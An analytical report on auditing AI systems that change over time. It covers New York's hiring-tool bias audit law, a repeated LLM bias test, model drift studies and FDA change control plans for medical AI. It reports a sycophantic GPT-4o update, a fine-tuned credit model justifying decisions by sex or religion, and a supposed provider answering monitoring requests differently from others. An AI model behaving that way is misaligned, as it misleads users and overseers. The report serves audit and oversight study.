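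Cen and Alur point out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York has therefore standardised only the final calculation of the ratio. Two tools with published ratios of 0.85 may have been audited using different kinds of data, periods and applicants, so a reader cannot safely compare the tools by their ratios.

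This freedom also makes it easier to shop for a favourable auditor. There is little evidence that employers did this in New York, and most of it consists of worries among people in the trade. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which audit providers feared that the law's vagueness would let bad actors cherry-pick data or comply in form only. They also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or models and reports the one with the best ratios. The summary has to describe the data behind the published result, but not the results the auditor discarded.

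### What employers published

In Wright and colleagues' study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

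These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Applicant-tracking software does not always score candidates, and an employer may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters do not rely on the score enough for the law to apply. Employers make that decision privately, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

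The audit reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.80. This could mean that most hiring tools treat groups roughly equally, but it could equally mean that employers with poor results stopped using the tool or found reasons why the law did not cover it. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

The city has no public repository of audits, and each employer posts its own somewhere on its website. Many replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same address. This was legal, because the law requires only the most recent audit, but it removed the earlier figure a reader would need to see whether the tool had changed. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies as they went, but still had to drop one report that disappeared before they saved it.

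### Enforcement

DCWP relied mostly on complaints. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants would have trouble providing if the employer had never sent the required notice. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The office had placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

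DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, none of which has been ruled on. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. All 32 companies had at least published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers. DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation.

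DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office. It refused to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. This refusal matters most because applicants seldom learn enough to complain.

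The fines are large enough to deter employers if they expect to pay them. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a whole year would owe at most $546,500. If skipping the audit saved it $50,000, it would lose money on average once the chance of being fined the maximum rose above about 9%. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare.

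Enforcement may be changing. Sam Levine, who ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection bureau under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's strategy for AI as enforcing existing laws. More inspectors would help find missing audits, but the law gives them no grounds to object to an audit that an update has made out of date.

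### Audit-washing and the case for the law

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and protect the practices they should expose. New York's law carries this risk because its audits can seem to prove more than they do. The law did not require employers to prove that their hiring software was unbiased, although news outlets reported when it took effect that companies now had to prove it "isn't sexist or racist". An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.40 could truthfully advertise it as independently audited. An honest vendor gains little from a careful audit if customers cannot tell it from a careless one.

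The law's defenders stress that the city acted when others had not. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and presents it as an example of cities and states acting without a comprehensive national law. DCWP set no fixed rules for test data, arguing that the field was moving too fast for them. That was reasonable in 2023, but the city's web page for the law still points to the same rule and guidance.

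The evidence the law has produced is a better argument for it. Because employers had to publish the numbers behind each ratio in roughly the same form, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one open dataset and show where the audits fall short. Few other audits of machine-learning systems give outsiders enough information to do this. A permanent public archive would make the dataset much easier to extend, and listing the tool's version number on every audit would let an employer check whether the 0.80 ratio on its website still applies to the tool it is using.

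## A bias test repeated over 13 months

New York's law lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, even if the hiring tool contains a rented language model that its provider changes during that time. Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich ran the same bias test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to study how well a result holds up after such changes. The results are in *Auditing a Moving Target*, a November 2026 preprint.

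### The invented founders

In each request, Facchini asked a language model to act as a venture capitalist. The model received a short startup pitch and the founder's name, pronouns and university, then returned a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder changed, so a consistent difference in the amount had to come from the founder's profile.

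The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Each name appeared with a famous and a less famous university in each of three countries: Harvard or Utah, Oxford or Sussex, and Tsinghua or the Harbin Institute of Technology. That makes 36 × 2 × 3, or 216 founder profiles. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Facchini sent each profile 25 times, and one run of one model took 5,400 requests.

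Facchini ran four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026, six models each judged six different pitches. The 46 runs made 248,400 requests in total. The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from 2026, Anthropic.

The test mainly measured how much extra money founders from elite universities received. Facchini does not claim this premium is unfair, since a degree is not a protected characteristic and may predict success. The test had no pass mark, and nobody issued a certificate. Facchini used ordinary paid access, so the providers did not influence the questions.

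### One identifier, a year apart

By September 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. Of the four original models, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier, the name a program uses to request a model. The identifier included a date, which normally indicates a fixed version.

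Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts as the year before. The table shows some of the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
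| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 in the first year to €13,000 in the second, while the average investment fell from about €121,000 to €116,000. Facchini tested together whether nine such effects had changed. If none had, differences this large would have appeared about 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005).

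The evidence for each separate change is much weaker. If all 5,400 answers are treated as independent, the fall in the elite premium and the loss of the French advantage are both statistically significant. But the answers about "Marie Martin" are not independent, because they all depend on what the model associates with that name, and only six of the names are French. When Facchini used the name as the unit of analysis and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change was significant. The pattern of bias probably changed, but the data do not show which parts did.

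The October run allows a comparison over the last five weeks. The elite premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks. The effects for female, Latinx and Kurdish founders changed almost as much in the five weeks as in the year, so their yearly changes may be noise.

### Successors and repeats

A vendor whose model is no longer available will often switch to the provider's replacement. All the replacements still favoured founders from elite universities, as did every other model on the original pitch. Across the six pitches, the premium was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically clear in 33. Most models gave a premium 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another, but Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so changes during the run could explain some of the difference.

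DeepSeek's replacement also showed more bias in whom it funded and less in how much it gave them. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. The replacement funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

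At Mistral, the premium fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Cohen's d nevertheless rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied less, which made the gap larger relative to the spread. Two auditors using the same answers could therefore disagree about whether the bias had shrunk or doubled, depending on which measure they used.

Facchini tested the old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI. The other three comparisons cannot separate the effect of replacing the model from anything else that changed over the year. The premium was about €25,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and €13,000 for GPT-4.1, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction either.

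Three of the models changed little in the five weeks to October. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and passed the strict test for a change, even though the identifier and settings were the same. The premium in GPT-5.6 Sol halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so the model may be unstable. Facchini repeated each run only once and cannot say how much Claude's results normally vary.

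### Version drift, product drift and evidence anchoring

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind the identifier but changes how it delivers the model, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with a new filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

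In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's responses don't mention it.

Under Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit result can serve as evidence depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who decides when the model changes. A hiring vendor that trains its own scoring model knows when it has retrained the model and the old result has lapsed, but a vendor that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed. If the bias is common to the whole class, it will probably persist after the change, but the old measurement of it will still expire.

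The theory suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, or regulators could require providers to keep versions fixed, give notice of changes and name the model in every response. The second seems more useful to an employer, who needs to know the size of a bias as well as its direction. An audit of the whole class might show that rented models favour elite founders, but the premium on the original pitch ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. The French advantage in GPT-4.1 also did not persist, and Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it seemed large and present in all models, which made it a favourable case for the claim that bias persists.

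### How much notice providers give

A vendor that learns of a change early enough can order a new audit before the old one expires. Facchini compared the notice periods that providers state for their generally available models with the notice they gave.

| Provider | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the model tested in 2025 |
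| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Facchini found only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a model will stay the same. The stated notice periods are in documentation that the provider can edit, and they cover only retirements, so a vendor may not be told about a new filter or an infrastructure change.

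Facchini classified these documents alone, with help from a language model, and read only public ones. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

### How far to trust the study

In 2025, Facchini did not record which model answered each request. Billing records roughly confirm which models answered for the other three, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so the comparison over the year relies on the saved code that made the requests. The change may have occurred because OpenAI served GPT-4.1 differently or put another model behind the identifier, but it is not possible to tell which from the answers.

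Facchini also developed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two dates. Only the hypothesis about different pitches had a direction fixed in advance. The first two comparisons therefore check that the theory fits the data, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. Facchini did not check whether people perceive the names as intended. The study is one preprint about one artificial task, and other researchers have not yet repeated it, though other evidence supports its broad finding that rented models change.

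### Other measurements of changing models

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. OpenAI released these openly as different versions, so the study is mostly evidence about what happens when a provider replaces a model.

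*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used one model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with the model being tested. It compared its October 2025 results with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Some change was to be expected because the model identifier was an alias, a general name that a provider can point to newer versions.

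The change was an improvement, so by October an August audit would have made the model look worse than it was, though outdated results can also be too favorable. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference between the two projects' methods is less likely to have caused the reversal. However, Kirgis and colleagues studied few conversations. They also found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the programming interface (API), which most researchers use for testing, as in the chat window. An auditor who tests only the API could therefore misjudge what the public uses.

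Even the provider may not notice that an update has caused harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, completed on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the model's tendency to please the user. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

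OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. An auditor who reran last year's tests would probably have passed the new version too, unless those tests covered flattery.

### Evidence of stability

Some rented models stay the same for months. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services from 10 providers. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first pieces of an answer. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they looked for shifts far outside the normal range.

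They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services and none on the other 160, which included OpenAI's 19. They observed the average service for less than three months, though, and the overall rate was 0.86 changes per service per year. The published series end in December 2025, so they can't show whether GPT-4.1 changed later in the year Facchini studied.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not share details, and two others did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether a change affects anybody. It costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could often detect even a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it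 needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a sensitive test that works without access to the model.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Renting such a model therefore does not guarantee that it will stay the same. A vendor controls the changes only if it runs the model on its own machines.

An older study, *ChatLog* (2023), also suggests some stability. It tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found a jump from March to April 2023 and another from June to July, but the model may not have changed in between. When scores change in sudden jumps, a result can be accurate for months and then suddenly be wrong, so auditors can't give every result a reasonable expiry date as they could if scores declined steadily.

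### Changes the vendor makes itself

Vendors also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on data for a narrower task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up made safety scores vary by a surprising amount. Testing once before fine-tuning and once after may therefore misrepresent the damage.

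In a case study in *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on software for finding and repairing such damage, researchers used 1,035 loan decisions to fine-tune an assistant that judges credit risk. On general safety tests, the share of harmful requests it refused fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts designed to provoke discriminatory lending, it refused none, and 96% of its answers justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that an auditor of a fine-tuned model needs tests specific to the model's new field.

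The auditor also needs to know how the model behaved before fine-tuning. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of 235 fine-tuned models, compared each one with its own base model because the base models already differed in safety and fairness.

Test results also depend on a model's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B reasons step by step before it answers, and its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, Qwen's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

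Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If a vendor did this after an audit, the model's parameters would stay the same, but the audit's result might no longer hold. Kaplan's findings come from two small models that he damaged on purpose, so they do not show how often this happens in commercial systems.

### Deciding whether an old result still holds

The auditor first needs to know which model is answering. The vendor should request a fixed version where the provider offers one and log the model name returned with each response. Facchini did both from 2026. These steps catch an announced replacement but not every change, since Claude's results changed while its model name stayed the same. A vendor also usually can't keep a copy of a model it rents.

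The next step is to rerun the original test with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Suppose the hiring tool shortlisted 20% of women last year and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 16%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the number of women needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary at these two rates. Detecting smaller changes requires far larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

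| Shortlisting rate after the change (20% before) | Women needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 |
| 16% | about 1,450 |
| 18% | about 6,000 |
| 19% | about 25,000 |

Checking whether the gap between men and women has widened by 4 points is even harder, because the auditor has to compare four rates. The auditor would need about 3,000 applicants in each of the four groups.

The auditor can save work by giving the same stored applications to both versions. Suppose 200 applications go through each, and the new version rejects eight women whom the old one shortlisted but shortlists nobody new. If the disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. The auditor needs the old version's answers on file to make this comparison.

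A small rerun can also lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that nothing has changed. Suppose the old version shortlisted 80 of 400 women and the new one 64 of a different 400, a fall from 20% to 16%. The standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.14), but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1, so they don't show that the rate is stable.

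An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the presumption. Before collecting data, the auditor sets the largest acceptable change, say 3 points, and presumes that the tool has changed by more than that. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and accepts the old result only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. If 3,000 women per version gave rates of 20% and 19%, the interval would run from −2.7 to +0.7, and the auditor would accept the old result. With 400 per version, the auditor could not accept it even if both rates were exactly 20%, because the interval would run from about −4.7 to +4.7.

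In Facchini's data, the elite premium in GPT-4.1 counts as equivalent in both years if the limit is 0.20 in Cohen's d, but none of the nine effects does if the limit is 0.10. Facchini had not fixed either limit in advance, and an auditor who can choose the limit after seeing the results can reach either conclusion. The regulator or buyer should probably set the limit, since the right value depends on how much harm a change would do.

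Kaplan recommends that evaluators also compare two samples from the same unchanged model. If the test finds a difference between them, the method is at fault. He also counts each underlying question once, even if he asks it in six different ways, for the same reason that Facchini counts names. An auditor who counts each wording separately will overstate the certainty of the result.

### Continuous auditing

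A yearly rerun could still leave a fault undetected for months. In 2022, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki argued that periodic audits do not suit systems that keep changing. Facchini describes their alternative, continuous auditing, as a nearly real-time check inside the organisation that runs the system. Benbouzid and colleagues want each audit report to set the criteria for the next audit.

The hiring tool's vendor could check every day which model answered and whether its outputs had shifted, and run the full bias test whenever something looked unusual. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, and staff might soon ignore them. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. However, a bias that grows slowly may never cross such a strict threshold.

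Facchini's main objection is that continuous auditing assumes whoever monitors the system can also change it. A vendor that rents its model could respond to a bad result by rewriting its prompt, moving its cut-off or switching to another provider, but it could not restore the old model. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them consistently while changing its answers to all other requests. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk the provider's reputation if anyone found out.

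Continuous auditing is also less independent, because the vendor's own staff run the tests and may be reluctant to report a fault. An outside auditor could examine the monitoring as a control, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and check the tests with a secret set of applications. The auditor would need access to the tool throughout the year, and someone would have to pay for this work.

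## US medical devices: approving the changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve some changes to a device's model in advance. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the test each one must pass in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the first version of the device. The maker can then retrain the model and release it without another review, as long as it keeps to the plan.

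### Why a cleared device is hard to retrain

The FDA reviews one version of a device for a stated use. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the FDA to find reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The maker pays the government a fee for the review but can't go to a rival agency if the FDA finds fault with the device.

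After clearance, the maker must file a new 510(k) before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or any major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Requiring a new application for each significant change works well for a surgical clamp, whose design rarely changes. But retraining a model can alter its answer for any patient, so a company that retrained every three months might have to file four applications a year. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If each needed a new application every quarter, the agency would have more than 1,000 extra reviews a year. Makers might also put off useful updates and leave an ageing model in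 service.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving changes to devices in advance, and it developed the idea in a January 2021 action plan. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker does not need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device must keep its intended use, and a device with premarket approval must also remain safe and effective.

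The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out what a plan should contain. The current edition, dated August 2025, lists the same three parts. Neither edition is binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include finishing similar guidance for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

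Section 515C also requires a company that files a 510(k) for a rival device to compare it with the version of the original device that the FDA reviewed, even if the original maker has since changed the device under its plan. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### The parts of a plan

According to the 2024 edition, the maker lists every planned change and the reason for it in the description of modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, while "retrain on new chest X-rays of adults to miss fewer collapsed lungs" might be acceptable. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider changes that the software makes automatically, but suggests the maker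 set boundaries for them.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, how the maker will determine the right answer for each case, and how it will keep test data away from the people who train the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.
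- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the data over time.
- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, which the maker must choose beforehand.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, how the maker will monitor it and, where relevant, how to restore the old one.

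The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan required comparison only with the previous version and allowed sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device flags, to be up to 3 points lower. Four updates could then reduce sensitivity from 90% to 78% without any of them failing.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers all the changes together. A model might do well after retraining alone or with a new X-ray machine alone, but badly with both changes.

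### What a plan can cover

The FDA considers a plan suitable for improving measured performance on the same kind of patients and data. A plan can also cover new sources of the same input, such as another brand of scanner, and better performance in a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorised the device. By law, it cannot cover changes to the intended use. The agency also thinks it would struggle to judge in advance most changes to the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for.

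The table gives some of the FDA's own examples, all hypothetical.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for intensive care | Retraining to cut false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A version for patients |
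| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different method of determining the right answer |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |

In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the maker could not follow the agreed method. The FDA treats this as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change made this way is likely to need a new application.

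### What users must be told

The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. When the maker releases a change, it should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The public summary of the authorisation should list the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, though makers may leave out trade secrets.

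The law requires adequate directions for use, and the FDA can require further notices for a particular device, but most of this list is only recommended. If a device's label must carry a unique identifier, however, each new version must have a new one. A hospital can then tell which version it has, whereas an employer in New York usually cannot tell whether a published bias audit covers the version it is using.

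### An X-ray model, from adults to children

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. The FDA cleared version 1 with 90% sensitivity. The plan allows the company to retrain the model on new X-rays of adults and requires it to test each new version on 400 new images that show a collapsed lung. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 85%. The plan also limits false alarms, because software that flagged every image would have 100% sensitivity but would not help the radiologist decide which to read first.

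After the first retraining, version 2 flags 368 of the 400 images, or 92%. The confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94%, and false alarms are within the limit, so version 2 passes. The company updates the label, informs the hospitals, keeps the results in its records and releases the new version without having to ask the FDA first.

A year later, version 3 flags 352 of 400, or 88%. This is above 85%, but the interval begins at about 84.5%, so version 3 fails. The company must record the failure and must not release it. Version 2 stays in service under the original clearance.

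The failure could also mean that version 2 now misses more cases as well, because hospitals have bought different X-ray machines or their patients have changed. The company can check this by running version 2 on the same 400 images, a step that the comparison with the latest version should include anyway.

If the company released version 3 despite the failure, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek a seizure or an injunction. These sanctions are far stronger than New York's fines for an unaudited hiring tool.

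A children's hospital then wants to use version 2. The company tests it on 400 X-rays of children with collapsed lungs, and it flags 95% of them. The company must still submit a new application before it can market the software for children, even if it changes nothing in the model, because the FDA cleared the software for adults. The original review did not cover, for example, how much harm a missed case could do to an infant. If the FDA had cleared the software for adults and children from the start, the plan could have included extra retraining on children's images.

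### How makers use plans

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 794 AI devices it studied, or 5.4%, had a plan. The FDA authorised these devices from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the results in more detail. A list of changes was reported for 90% of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%.

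Of the plans that included a way to notify users, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, 33% used notices in the software and 30% used direct correspondence. More than half used at least two methods. A radiologist who received only a revised manual could easily miss that the software had changed.

A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment and optimising the algorithm. The public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring or a threshold that would trigger retraining. The FDA's database and its summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 devices, so any count of plans is approximate.

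Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity and suspect there are unidentified barriers. Timing probably explains some of it, since the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024.

Neither study measured how devices performed after an update, though recalls provide some evidence about devices in general. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. Full FDA review therefore does not catch every fault. But these figures do not show how many recalls followed an update, so they cannot settle whether plans make devices safer.

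### Who checks each change

Under a plan, the maker collects the data, trains the model, runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. No outsider checks the result before release.

The FDA has published evidence that manufacturers' tests often need correcting. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the agency to let companies with one cleared device launch similar ones without a 510(k), in return for extra safeguards such as monitoring after launch. The company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that regulation is keeping useful tools from American radiologists, and it expects a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

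The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports that the agency reviewed several years of devices cleared under one product code and found that it had put every application on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of these makers already had a similar authorised device. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice a fault. When software flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether it was right.

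This is a strong argument against letting makers design their own tests without review, but a weaker one against plans, because the FDA examines a plan's test method in advance. The agency suggested plans as an alternative in the same decision. Even with a plan, though, the maker could apply a good method badly or dishonestly.

Suppose the X-ray company's retrained model has a true sensitivity of exactly 85%. It would pass a single test by luck about 2.5% of the time. If the company trained ten equally poor models, tested each on new images and released the first to pass, it would have about a 22% chance of releasing one. The FDA wants makers to record failures, but it allows another test if the cause of a failure had nothing to do with the plan. Honest companies need this exception when, for example, someone has loaded the wrong images, but a company determined to pass could abuse it.

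Quality-system rules, which govern how a maker designs and produces its devices, provide some protection. The maker must review, approve and document design changes, and keep the records for the device's expected life, with a minimum of two years after release. FDA inspectors can therefore check later whether version 3 failed, much as inspectors of financial auditors read the auditors' working papers. Since February 2026, these rules have mostly consisted of ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA considers substantially similar to its old requirements.

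The FDA must reject a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the maker's production methods or controls break these rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance over such a violation only if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Most radiology AI devices go through 510(k), so this weaker condition applies to them. An inspection may also come long after a faulty version has reached patients.

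Reviewing every change in full would catch more of these faults before release, but it would require the 1,000 or more extra applications estimated earlier. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would take less work. The FDA would rerun the tests for a random sample of updates on its own secret X-rays. The guidance does not include this step.

### What other regulators would need

To copy this approach, a regulator elsewhere would first need the power to block changes it has not approved. Device makers have a reason to give the FDA a plan for future changes, because without one they may have to file a new application. A vendor of hiring tools in New York can update its product freely, so it would gain nothing from a plan. The EU AI Act gives providers a similar incentive, because changes they planned for in the first assessment do not require a new one.

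The regulator would also need a measurable pass mark. Specialists can usually establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung, but recruiters may disagree about who was qualified for a job. A plan for the hiring tool could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 on a fixed set of applications. Meeting that minimum would not prove the tool fair, but an inspector could check it. The regulator would need staff to carry out inspections, and users would need a simple way to report faults.

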